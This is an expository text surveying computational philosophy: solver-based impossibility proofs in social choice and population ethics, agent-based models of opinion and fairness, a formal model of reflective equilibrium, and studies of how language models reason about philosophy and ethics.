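*Automated Reasoning for SCT*, a set of tutorial slides by Endriss (2023), shows how to encode such a question for a solver, using rules that choose winners as the example. Each variable stands for a statement such as "with the 17th set of ballots, the clinic is among the winners". Any way of marking these statements true or false describes a rule, as long as every set of ballots has at least one winner. Further formulas about the same variables express the conditions. If the solver finds a way to make all the formulas true, it has found a rule that meets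 the conditions. If it shows that there is none, it has proved an impossibility theorem for that number of voters and options. Tang and Lin's formula for Arrow's conditions had 35,973 variables and 106,354 clauses.

To cover more voters and options, Tang and Lin proved by hand that a good rule for a large case would yield a good rule for a smaller one. If a rule met the conditions for four options, we could get a rule for three by having every voter rank one option last and then deleting it from society's ranking. The new rule still satisfies unanimity and independence, and they prove that for at least one choice of the deleted option it has no dictator. We can remove a voter by filling in her ballot with a copy of someone else's. Repeating these steps would turn a good rule for millions of voters into a good rule for two voters and three options, which the computer has shown doesn't exist.

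*Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014), a comment on this kind of work, points out that Arrow's theorem already had several proofs, some more insightful than the computational ones. With two voters, the main idea of a standard proof is short. Suppose Ada prefers the clinic to the school, Ben disagrees, and society sides with Ada. Now let Ada rank the projects clinic, school, road, and let Ben rank them school, road, clinic. Society still puts the clinic above the school, by independence, and it puts the school above the road because both voters do. It must then put the clinic above the road, so Ada wins that disagreement too. Similar steps extend her success to every pair, which makes her a dictator. This argument explains why a dictator emerges, whereas the solver's result shows only that nothing else is possible.

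When Tang and Lin dropped unanimity and the ban on dictators, their computer search found that only 94 of the 10²⁸ rules satisfy independence. Two of these are dictatorships, two always return the reverse of one voter's ranking, and six ignore the ballots. The other 84 switch between two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring options, for example by always putting the road last and letting the voters decide between the clinic and the school. Tang and Lin concluded that independence causes most of the conflict between the conditions. Robert Wilson had proved a closely related theorem in 1972, so this wasn't entirely new, but the count of 94 makes it easier to see how restrictive independence is. That gives someone who has to drop a condition a reason to scrutinize independence, though a very demanding ideal can still be correct.

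### Liberty and unanimity

Tang and Lin used the same method on a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen proved that unanimity conflicts with a liberal condition, which requires that at least two people each have some choice that is theirs alone to make, such as which flowers to plant in their own garden.

Suppose there is one free flying lesson. Ada thinks flying is dangerous and would like nobody to take the lesson, but she would rather go herself than let reckless Ben go. Ben would enjoy the lesson and doesn't want it wasted, but he would most like timid Ada to go because he thinks it would do her good. If the choice between Ada going and nobody going is Ada's to make, then nobody going is better than Ada going. If the choice between Ben going and nobody going is Ben's to make, then Ben going is better than nobody going. But both prefer Ada going to Ben going, so by unanimity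 Ada going is better than Ben going. This is another cycle, in which each of the three outcomes is worse than one of the others.

One reply is that Ben's wish that Ada should go is meddling, so it shouldn't count, even when it agrees with her own ranking. Another is that people may agree to trade away their rights. The theorem shows that a liberal who also believes in respecting unanimous preferences needs a reply, but it gives no reason to prefer either of these.

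### Searching for conflicts that nobody has noticed

Tang and Lin chose by hand which conditions to test, but Geist and Endriss also automated this step in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014). Their conditions concern how to rank sets of options when one cannot control which option is finally chosen from the set. This matters for elections because they can end in ties, and we need to know which ties a voter would prefer to tell whether she could gain by voting insincerely.

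Geist and Endriss took 20 principles from the literature and tested about a million combinations of them, with up to eight options. At one second per test, this would have taken about 100 days, but their program needed about a day because it skipped tests whose results it could infer. For instance, if some principles conflict, adding another principle won't remove the conflict. Less obviously, adding more options won't either. They proved this second fact for all principles of a certain logical form, so they didn't need a new induction for every theorem.

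The search found 84 impossibility theorems, in each of which the conflict disappears if one drops any of the principles. Some were already known, many follow directly from others on the list, and one is trivial, since it concerns a person who both likes and dislikes uncertainty. But several were new, and one involved four principles that specialists had published as consistent in 2000. Suppose a voter prefers candidate a to b, b to c, and c to d, and let {a, c} be a tie between a and c that someone else will break. The four principles are roughly these:

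- **Dominance:** a win for a is better than {a, b}, which is better than a win for b, and so on for other pairs.
- **Independence:** if one set is better than another, adding the same new candidate to both doesn't reverse the order.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** a certain win for b is better than {a, c}, and so on for any candidate who lies between two others.
- **Top monotonicity:** {a, d} is better than {b, d}, and in general a tie improves if a better candidate replaces the better of the two.

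Each of these is plausible for a cautious voter, but they lead to a contradiction in four steps:

1. By uncertainty aversion, {b} is better than {a, c}. Adding d to both, {b, d} is at least as good as {a, c, d}.
2. By dominance, {c, d} is better than {d}. Adding a to both, {a, c, d} is at least as good as {a, d}.
3. By top monotonicity, {a, d} is better than {b, d}.
4. From steps 2 and 3, {a, c, d} is better than {b, d}, which contradicts step 1.

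The specialists had claimed that only one ordering satisfies the principles. It compares the worst members of two sets first and looks at the best members only if the worst are the same. In 2003 Arlegi pointed out that this ordering violates independence. It ranks {b} above {a, c}, but when d, the worst option, is added to both sets, their worst members are the same, and {a, c, d} ranks above {b, d} because a is better than b. The search showed that no other ordering satisfies the principles either. Once Geist and Endriss knew from the program's results what to prove, they found it easy to write the proof by hand.

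### Efficiency, honesty and equal treatment

Lotteries might avoid some of these conflicts. If two people want different things, any fixed choice favours one of them, but tossing a coin treats them equally. Ancient Athens chose officials by lot.

*Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) proves that if there are at least four voters and four options, no rule that turns ballots into a lottery can meet all of four conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike and all options alike. It must be efficient, meaning that it never selects a lottery if another would be better for some voters and worse for none, however strong their preferences are. And no voter should be able to lie about her ranking and get a lottery that is better for her however strong her preferences are.

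One natural candidate is random serial dictatorship. It puts the voters in a random order, and the first keeps only her favourite options, the second keeps his favourites among those, and so on. Nobody can gain by lying, but the rule can be wasteful, as this example of theirs shows:

| Voter | Likes best | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and c | | b and d |
| 2 | b and d | | a and c |
| 3 | a and d | b | c |
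| 4 | b and c | a | d |

Here the rule gives a and b a 7/24 chance each, and c and d a 5/24 chance each. Tossing a coin between a and b would be better for voters 3 and 4 and no worse for anyone else. Every voter has a one-half chance of getting a favourite under either lottery, but the coin toss removes the 5/24 chance that voters 3 and 4 each have of getting their worst option.

A rule called maximal lotteries meets every condition except the one about lying. If the voters choose in a fixed order instead of a random one, the rule is efficient and nobody can gain by lying, but it doesn't treat voters alike. So the designer of such a rule must accept some inefficiency, some incentive to lie or some unequal treatment, and the theorem doesn't establish which is least bad.

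Brandl and colleagues used an SMT solver, which resembles a SAT solver but can also handle inequalities between numbers such as probabilities. The solver reduced the conflict to 94 constraints on 47 sets of ballots. The researchers translated these into a proof that Isabelle verified, so readers don't have to trust the program that wrote the formula. Another group's paper, *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022), on rules that prevent candidates from acting as spoilers, used Lean to verify that the SAT formula itself was correct.

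Searches can also find voting rules that satisfy our ideals. One ideal is that an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes should win. Another is that nobody should get a worse result by voting than by staying at home. Hervé Moulin proved that these two ideals conflict when there are at least four options and at least 25 voters. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) lowered the figure to 12 voters, and the solver found a rule that satisfies both ideals for four options and up to 11 voters.

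### How many people should there be?

Voting rules apply to a fixed set of people, but some questions about justice concern how many people there should be. Total utilitarians think the best population is the one with the greatest total well-being. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of one trillion, while two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each have a total of two trillion. Total utilitarians therefore have to prefer the second population, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion.

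Rejecting total utilitarianism isn't enough to avoid it, because a second argument relies on comparisons that many other people accept:

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 |
| A+ | The same million at 100, and another million at 40 |
| B | 2 million people at 80 |

A+ doesn't seem worse than A, since it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has more well-being and distributes it equally. But B seems worse than A, because everyone in it is worse off than the people in A. These three judgments can't all be true if "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. Someone who gives up the third judgment and repeats the argument will eventually arrive at a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living.

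Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encoded this paradox in Isabelle. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others had proposed to escape it by denying that "better than" is transitive, which many people find too drastic. Parent and Benzmüller tested weaker principles that could replace transitivity. If we require only that betterness never runs in a circle, the contradiction disappears. If we instead allow only for differences too small to notice, so that x can equal y and y equal z without x equalling z, the contradiction remains. A third principle is that if x is strictly better than y and y than z, then x is strictly better than z. Under this principle and one standard definition of "best", the contradiction remains if there are finitely many possible worlds but disappears if there are infinitely many.

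This gives philosophers a more precise choice than keeping or dropping transitivity. But someone who keeps all three judgments has to hold that A is better than B and B is better than A+, while A isn't better than A+. Parent and Benzmüller leave it to philosophers to decide whether their work makes the repugnant conclusion more or less attractive.

Machine checking could also help with the many impossibility theorems that people have proved by hand in this field. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, corrects an apparent problem in the sixth theorem of a series by Gustaf Arrhenius, the one Arrhenius favoured. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) finds a way to avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion, that adding some people with bad lives can be better than adding more people with good ones. However, it describes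 this success as superficial and concludes that we have to reject or weaken some desirable conditions because they can't all be satisfied. A solver can list the sets of conditions that can be satisfied together, but choosing among those sets requires a normative premise.

### Simulated opinions

A search covers every possible rule but leaves out how people influence one another. Philosophers study that influence with agent-based models, which simulate many interacting agents. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, for example, each agent repeatedly adopts the average of the opinions within a threshold distance of its own.

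Suppose three agents hold the opinions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the threshold is 0.25, the first averages 0.3 and 0.5 and moves to 0.4, the third moves to 0.6, and the middle one stays at 0.5. All three are now within 0.25 of one another, so at the next step they agree on 0.5. If the threshold is 0.15, no agent is close enough to influence another, so their opinions never change.

With a larger population whose opinions start out at random, a threshold of 0.01 leaves many small groups. Higher thresholds produce two camps, and still higher ones produce a single camp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the change from two camps to one happens quickly, between about 0.22 and 0.26. So two permanent camps can form without any fanatics, even if everyone is willing to compromise with people whose opinions aren't too far from their own, and a slightly higher threshold can bring the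 camps together. This isn't evidence about any actual society, since nobody has shown that real voters average numbers with a sharp cut-off. The model also doesn't include a correct opinion, so a consensus in it doesn't mean that the group has got something right.

Robert Axelrod's model of culture also produces a divided society, but through a different process. It places 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid and gives each five features, such as cooking or style of dress, with ten possible traits for each feature. Neighbours interact more often the more traits they share, and when they interact, one copies a trait from the other. Although each interaction makes two agents more alike, the population usually doesn't become uniform. It settles into a median of three regions, which share no traits with their neighbours and so can no longer influence them. The number of regions depends heavily on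 the set-up. With 15 traits per feature instead of ten, there are about 20 regions, and with 15 features instead of five, the average is 1.2.

Modellers also have to say exactly what they mean by "polarisation". The encyclopedia cites Bramson and colleagues, who found that the term covers different things in different models. Others have used simulations to argue that polarisation can be rational. Kevin Dorst, for example, argues that people who aim at the truth can drift apart if each is better at finding flaws in evidence against their own view. If he is right, lasting disagreement among citizens doesn't by itself show that they are reasoning badly, which removes one argument for leaving decisions to experts.

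### Dividing a cake

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms used a model to study why people so often divide things equally. Two players each demand some number of slices of a ten-slice cake. If the demands total ten or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Members of a large population meet at random to play, and demands that earn more cake than average become more common in the next generation.

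If everyone demands five slices, everyone gets five. Someone who demands six gets nothing and someone who demands four gets only four, so equal division is stable. A population in which two thirds demand four slices and one third demand six is also stable. Those who demand four always get four. Those who demand six get six only when they meet someone who demands four, which happens two thirds of the time, so they also average four. A newcomer who demands five would succeed only against those who demand four and would average about 3.3. This population wastes cake, and its members do worse on average than they would with equal division.

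Which outcome evolves depends on the starting mixture of demands. When Skyrms drew starting mixtures at random, about 62 percent of the runs ended in equal division, and most of the rest ended in mixtures like the one above. He found that equal division becomes more likely if players tend to meet others who make the same demand. But greedy players would gain by seeking out modest ones, which would make equal division less likely. So the 62 percent depends on who meets whom and on how Skyrms drew the starting mixtures, and it isn't an estimate of how likely fairness was to evolve in human history.

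Even a perfect explanation of how a norm arose wouldn't show that people ought to follow it. In *Editorial introduction to the Topical Issue "Computer Modeling in Philosophy"*, Grim (2019) describes a model by Rory Smead and Patrick Forber in which a form of spite, harming others while also harming oneself, evolves easily in populations whose size fluctuates. If evolving in a simulation were enough to justify equal shares, it would also justify spite. Skyrms was asking how the norm of equal shares could have arisen, not whether it is right.

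The model can still matter to a debate about justice. Skyrms's agents have no moral insight, yet they often end up with equal division. Equal division may still reflect a special moral insight, but showing this requires more support than the claim that nothing else could explain why it is so common.

### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a model that has played a large part in arguments for democracy. In the model, agents look for high spots on a circle of 2,000 spots, each with a random height up to 100. Each agent has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, in a fixed order, which makes 1,320 possible agents. An agent with steps 3, 7 and 10 checks the spot three ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with seven and ten, and repeats this cycle until none of the three steps leads higher. In a group, the next agent starts where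 the last one stopped, and they continue until none of them can reach a higher spot.

Hong and Page compared groups of the ten agents that did best alone with groups of ten agents chosen at random. The random groups reached an average height of about 94.5, and the groups of top performers about 92.6. The top performers tend to have similar steps, so they get stuck in the same places, whereas a random group is more likely to include an agent that can find a higher point. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has drawn on this result to argue that large, inclusive assemblies can make better decisions than small groups of experts.

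In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem Hong and Page published alongside the simulations is nearly trivial once one grants its assumptions, and that the simulations show the benefits of randomness, not diversity. Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the random groups succeed because they are diverse, and that choosing them at random is only a way of getting that diversity. Singer seems right about the mechanism, since a random draw that happened to produce ten agents with the same steps would do no better than one of them working alone.

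More damagingly, the result depends on the landscape. When heights are completely random, an agent that does well on one circle has little advantage on the next, so the "best" agents are hardly experts. Grim, Singer and others reported in 2019 that on smoother landscapes, where neighbouring spots have similar heights, ability carries over from one problem to another and groups of top performers can do better than random groups. They advised against reading the original result too broadly. Applying it to a parliament would require knowing which kind of landscape the parliament's problems resemble, which can't be learned from the simulation.

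The model also assumes that all agents agree about how high each spot is. This might reasonably represent an assembly whose members all want the cheapest way to shorten hospital waiting times. It doesn't represent an assembly in which some members care most about waiting times and others about taxes, because a spot that is high for one member may be low for another.

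## Computing the balance between judgments and principles

Before people can look for the best policy, they have to work out what they value. Many philosophers recommend doing this through reflective equilibrium, a method in which a person compares her judgments with general principles and changes one or the other until they fit.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked in 1955 what justifies the rules of logic. He answered that we change a rule if it allows an inference we aren't willing to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change. John Rawls applied this method to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called it reflective equilibrium.

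Sometimes people revise a principle to fit a judgment. Cleo believes that lying is always wrong, until a man with a knife asks her where her friend is hiding. She is more confident that it is acceptable to lie to him than she ever was in the principle, so she changes it to allow lies that prevent violence.

In other cases, people give up the judgment. Ben pays a married employee more than a single one for the same work because the married one has a family to feed, and he thinks this is fair. He also believes that equal work deserves equal pay. When he notices the conflict, he finds that he can't give up the principle, so he concludes that his pay scheme is unfair.

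Judgments can be general as well as about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's remark that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality". A judgment is something the person actually believes, whereas a principle is a candidate for summing up her moral outlook, and a single belief can be both, as Ben's belief about equal pay is.

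In narrow reflective equilibrium, only the judgments and principles about the topic have to fit together. Wide reflective equilibrium also requires them to fit background theories, such as a psychological account of what makes people suffer or a philosophical account of what a person is. Ben's new view could pass the narrow test and fail the wide one if it conflicts with his beliefs about what wages are for.

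### A formal model

Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, take the method's popularity as a sign that its main idea suits many philosophers. But critics have complained that it is too vague to be any use, since it doesn't tell Cleo or Ben how to choose between changing a principle and changing a judgment. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, responded with a version exact enough for a computer to run. It has four components:

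- **Sentences:** a fixed list of the sentences that matter to the topic, together with their negations.
- **Arguments:** a fixed web of valid arguments that connect the sentences, such as "if this one is true, so is that one".
- **Commitments:** the sentences the person currently accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict in ways that only the arguments bring out.
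- **Theory:** a set of sentences from the list that serve as principles. Unlike the commitments, it must be fully consistent.

A score measures how good a combination of commitments and theory is. It is a weighted sum of three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

Z = w₁A + w₂S + w₃F

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ can't be negative and must add up to 1.

**Account** (A) measures how well the theory matches the commitments. The program adds 1 penalty point for each commitment the theory contradicts, 1 for each commitment that doesn't follow from the theory, and 0.3 for each sentence that follows from the theory but isn't among the commitments. If D is the total penalty and N is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation as one, then A = 1 − (D/N)².

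**Systematicity** (S) is higher when few principles imply many sentences. If a theory's p principles imply c sentences, including the principles themselves, then S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)². An empty theory gets 0.

**Faithfulness** (F) measures how fully a person keeps her initial commitments. If she has dropped or reversed L of them, then F = 1 − (L/N)². Adding new commitments does not lower F.

The squares make small mismatches almost free and large ones expensive.

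The program alternates between two steps. It first holds the commitments fixed and finds the theory that gives the highest score, then holds that theory fixed and finds the best commitments. It breaks ties at random and stops when neither step changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends.

### One round of adjustment

Consider an invented case with four sentences, one of which concerns the doctor's lie from the beginning of this subject:

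1. Lying is always wrong.
2. It is wrong to lie to sell a faulty car.
3. It is wrong to lie to get out of repaying a loan.
4. It is wrong for a doctor to lie to a dying patient to spare her fear.

The first sentence implies each of the others. Ada initially accepts sentences 2 and 3 and rejects sentence 4. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, which Beisbart and colleagues used for their own examples.

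The program first looks for a theory. Ada's commitments haven't changed yet, so faithfulness is 1 for every candidate. The table shows three of the candidates.

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is always wrong | 0.894 | 1 | 0.963 |
| Lying to sell a faulty car is wrong | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |
| Ada's three judgments, each as a principle | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.861 |

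The first theory contradicts Ada's judgment about the doctor, which adds 1 point to its penalty, and contains a principle she hasn't accepted, which adds 0.3. Its account score is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. The third theory fits her judgments much better but needs three principles. With these weights simplicity matters more, so the program chooses the first theory.

The second step adjusts Ada's commitments to that theory. In each of the three options below she also accepts the principle itself.

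| What Ada does about the doctor | Account | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still thinks the lie permissible | 0.938 | 1 | 0.978 |
| Has no opinion | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| Decides the lie is wrong | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

The program has Ada decide that the doctor may not lie. Another round changes nothing. No other combination of theory and commitments scores higher, and Ada's theory now implies all her commitments and nothing else. Beisbart and colleagues call a state that meets these two conditions a full equilibrium.

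### What people have to supply

The program did the searching, scoring and comparing. People supplied the sentences, the arguments, Ada's starting commitments, the weights and the formulas for A, S and F. Changing any of these inputs can change the verdict on the doctor.

Suppose someone adds a fifth sentence to the list: a lie is permissible if it spares the hearer needless fear, and wrong otherwise. Given the obvious facts about cars, loans and dying patients, this principle implies all three of Ada's original judgments. It scores 0.995 in the first step, against 0.964 for the ban on lying. Once Ada accepts it and rejects the ban, her score reaches the maximum of 1, and she still thinks the doctor may lie. So the program led her to judge the doctor's lie wrong only because the list lacked a better principle. The program can't add one, because the list stays fixed throughout.

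The model also assumes that the arguments are valid, so someone has to formalise them first and decide, for example, whether a comforting half-truth counts as a lie.

The weights are harder to justify, since nobody starts out believing that simplicity should have a weight of 0.55. Beisbart and colleagues describe several ways to choose them. The method itself might fix some weights, the weights might vary with the topic, or each person might set her own. They note that the last option would make the method's advice less specific and might make it seem arbitrary.

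For the first option, they suggest looking for weights that give plausible results. In ethics, this means relying on judgments about which results are plausible, but the method is supposed to test such judgments. A defender could reasonably say that weights and judgments should also be adjusted to each other, but then a person has to make those adjustments outside the program.

### How often the process finds the best state

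Ada's case also shows how the process can go wrong. If the weights for the earlier list of four sentences are changed to 0.7 for account, 0.2 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, the program selects the theory made of her three judgments, by 0.946 to 0.926. Ada then adds the conclusion that lying isn't always wrong, which raises her score to 0.95, and the process stops. Yet she would score 0.994 if she accepted the ban and condemned the doctor's lie. She can't reach that state because she would have to change her theory and her commitments together, and changing either one alone lowers her score.

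Beisbart and colleagues tested how common this is, using a web of seven sentences. One sentence implies three of the others and the negation of a fourth, and a rival sentence has similar implications for an overlapping group. From 500 random starting points, the process ended in a best-scoring state 95 percent of the time, and 75 percent of those states were full equilibria. When they instead used four chosen starting points and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88 and 65 percent.

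These results don't hold for a wider range of cases. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran the original model and three variants on 200 randomly generated webs of six to nine sentences, with 36 combinations of weights. Their chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that the original model ended in a best-scoring state in 75 percent of runs. Many starting points had several best-scoring states, and the process found only about half of those states.

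Full equilibria were much rarer. According to the chapter *Full RE States*, only about 9 percent of the original model's runs ended in one, compared with roughly 71 percent in the first of the earlier tests (75 percent of 95 percent). The share fell as the number of sentences grew. This matters less if justification comes in degrees, since someone can improve her views without making them fit perfectly. But anyone who thinks only a full equilibrium justifies a moral view should expect the procedure to fail most of the time.

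The process finds a best-scoring state more often when systematicity has more weight and account has less. But the best-scoring states are more likely to be full equilibria when account has a lot of weight. A user who chooses weights that make a best-scoring state easy to find may therefore get one that isn't fully coherent.

Even the squares in the formulas affect the results. One variant leaves them out, so that account, for example, is 1 − D/N. *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* proves that, for this variant, every best-scoring state is a full equilibrium if account has more weight than faithfulness. If faithfulness has more weight, every best-scoring state keeps all the initial commitments, however badly they fit. When the two weights are nearly equal, a tiny change in them can therefore switch the method from revising judgments freely to never giving any up.

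Another weakness is in the measure of systematicity. *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness* points out that every theory with just one principle gets the maximum score of 1, however little follows from it. In Ada's case, the narrow theory about selling cars therefore scored as high as the ban on all lying, though a moral philosopher would probably not call a theory systematic because it condemns one dishonest car sale. In the original model, 73 percent of the best-scoring states had the maximum systematicity score, and the chapter suggests that this flaw may be partly responsible.

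Freivogel and Cacean conclude that they can't say in general how well any version performs, because so much depends on the set-up. Larger cases are also impractical to compute. A reconstruction of one well-known article about runaway trolleys uses 25 sentences, each of which a person can accept, reject or leave open, so the program would have to compare about 850 billion possible sets of commitments at a single step. A variant that changes only one sentence at a time avoids this, but with the original formulas it reached a best-scoring state in only 35 percent of runs.

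### Do different people end up in the same place?

In one of the seven-sentence examples, the starting point fits the two rival principles equally well. The program picks between them at random, so the same person can end up with either of two contradictory theories.

Different starting points cause more disagreement than ties do. Another set of simulations used 13,000 random webs of seven sentences, each with two random starting points. The weights were 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. About half the starting points led to a full equilibrium, and in 77 percent of those cases the process could reach only one full equilibrium. But among the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same only 27 percent of the time.

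The process did bring people closer together. The researchers counted two sets of views as compatible if someone could hold both without contradicting herself. Among pairs that reached full equilibria, 7 percent were compatible at the start and 31 percent at the end. The preference for simple theories seems to explain much of this, because the share of compatible pairs rose when systematicity had more weight and fell when it had less. Two people can therefore come to agree because they both prefer simple theories, and simplicity may or may not be a good guide in ethics.

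A further test covered every possible starting point in each of 30 webs. With seven sentences, there are 2,186 starting points, excluding having no views at all. The median number that led to a full equilibrium was 870, and the median number of different equilibria was only 22. So most combinations of the sentences are ruled out, but no individual sentence or its negation is, since each belonged to some full equilibrium in all 30 webs.

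### Coherence is not truth

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can be said to be justified in believing a principle if she holds it in reflective equilibrium with her other relevant beliefs. Unlike approaches that treat certain moral beliefs as fixed foundations, this method may require any belief to change. Critics object that beliefs can fit one another perfectly and still be false.

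A slave-owner might think it permissible to sell a child away from her mother, whip a man who runs away and keep everything his slaves produce. All three judgments follow from the principle that the interests of slaves don't count. Once he accepts that principle, he scores 1 for account because his theory implies exactly what he believes, 1 for systematicity because it has only one principle, and 1 for faithfulness because he hasn't had to give anything up. His total score is therefore 1, which is higher than the 0.994 for Ada, who changed her mind about the doctor.

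The program's calculation is correct. It works with the pattern of arguments between sentences, and the slave-owner's pattern is the same as that of someone with three decent judgments and a decent principle that supports them. The 30 webs show the same problem without a historical example. A sentence and its negation each belonged to some full equilibrium, but they can't both be true, so a full equilibrium can't guarantee truth.

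One reply is that the starting judgments need some credibility of their own. When several witnesses describe the same car, their agreement is good evidence about the car if they are honest and independent, but not if they are all repeating one rumour. Rawls therefore began from considered judgments, the ones people make when they are calm, informed and have nothing to gain. The slave-owner's judgments about slavery don't qualify, because he has a great deal to gain from them. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, likewise argue that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position.

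The model shows how much depends on this reply. If faithfulness has no weight, every one-principle theory gets a perfect score as long as the person accepts exactly what follows from it. A ban on lying, a duty to lie and the slave-owner's principle then all tie. Only faithfulness to the person's starting judgments can separate them, so the best-scoring theory can be no more trustworthy than the judgments that favoured it.

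But the model favors staying close to the initial commitments, whether they are good or bad, and counts them all equally. Beisbart and colleagues say they could easily add a weight for each commitment but left this out to keep the model simple. The slave-owner's judgments could then count for very little, but only if someone decided to give them a low weight.

This reply also must not make the method too conservative. The philosopher Richard Brandt, among others, objected that reflective equilibrium mostly preserves the opinions people already have. Beisbart and colleagues answer that how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness. That is true of the model, but it means that a reformer and a traditionalist could run the same program on the same judgments and each get the result they wanted by setting that weight differently.

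Defenders of wide equilibrium reply that the slave-owner's principle must also fit what he knows about human beings and his general views about why anyone's interests matter. The original model is narrow, but Beisbart and colleagues explain how to widen it by adding a fixed background theory that the person's theory and commitments may not contradict.

Suppose the background includes the claims that slaves suffer as their owners do and that equal suffering matters equally. The slave-owner's principle then contradicts the background, so the program can't select it. The first claim is factual and there is plenty of evidence for it, while the second is normative. Without the second claim, the slave-owner could admit that slaves suffer but deny that their suffering counts, and by Hume's law the facts alone wouldn't refute him.

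Wide equilibrium is therefore most effective against people whose moral views rest on factual mistakes. Many defenders of slavery falsely claimed, for instance, that slaves felt less pain or couldn't manage their own lives, and evidence could count against these claims. It is less effective against someone who has the facts right but rejects the normative part of the background. Simulations on random webs can't show how often widening would correct a bad starting point, because the sentences in these webs have no content, so there is no right answer to compare the results with.

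## How well language models reason about philosophy and ethics

Unlike the reflective-equilibrium program, a language model doesn't need a list of principles to choose from. If you ask it when a doctor may lie to a dying patient, it will propose several principles within seconds, along with objections to each. Whether they are any good is another matter, and being good at philosophy involves at least four abilities:

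- **Reporting positions:** stating what Kant thought about lying, or which answer most philosophers favour.
- **Constructing arguments:** giving reasons for or against telling the patient the truth.
- **Judging arguments:** recognising which of two objections does more damage.
- **Originating a view worth having:** proposing something about lying that specialists haven't considered and would want to.

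Many students are good at the first of these abilities but bad at the last. Most studies of language models test only one or two of them, so a high score is weak evidence of skill in the others.

### Reporting positions

An informal test, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 how they would answer 40 questions from Bourget and Chalmers's survey if they had opinions. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 all favoured moral realism and egalitarianism, the most popular answers among philosophers. On normative ethics, DeepSeek-R1 chose deontology, GPT-4o and Claude chose virtue ethics, and Gemini chose a mixture.

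The answers were not always consistent. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that rules guide action "even in trolley scenarios". But when asked whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, it answered yes and gave a consequentialist reason. Many deontologists would also divert the trolley, but they would try to justify this on deontological grounds. The model gave the standard answer to each question, but it doesn't seem to have derived one from another.

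Imitating a particular philosopher is harder. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) gave the language model GPT-3 extra training on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. They put ten questions to Dennett and collected four answers to each from the model. Readers then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, where guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51 percent of the time, although the researchers had expected 80 percent. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while the 98 ordinary participants did little better than guessing. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

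The experiment measured how well GPT-3, which had trained on millions of Dennett's words, could report and imitate a position. The experts were trying to recognise Dennett, not to find the best argument. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of how researchers use language models, is therefore too generous in taking such studies to suggest that GPT-3 could write texts comparable to those of professional philosophers.

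Someone can also know a position without being able to use it. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) test language models for both abilities in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*. They point out that judges working from the same statutes and precedents can rule differently because they disagree about what law is. One task in their benchmark tests whether a model understands these views of law, and the other tests whether it can apply them in legal reasoning. For example, a model might correctly explain that legal positivists think an unjust rule can still be valid law, but then argue on a positivist's behalf that a statute is invalid because it is unjust.

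### Giving reasons and advice

In Alan Turing's test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni et al., 2024) adapted it to moral explanations. The researchers paired passages by GPT-4 on why certain acts are or aren't wrong with passages by undergraduates, and showed them to a representative sample of 299 American adults. Before the participants knew that a machine was involved, they rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every scale, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. Once they knew, they identified GPT-4's passages more often than chance would predict. The researchers suggest that participants may have recognized these passages because they were better.

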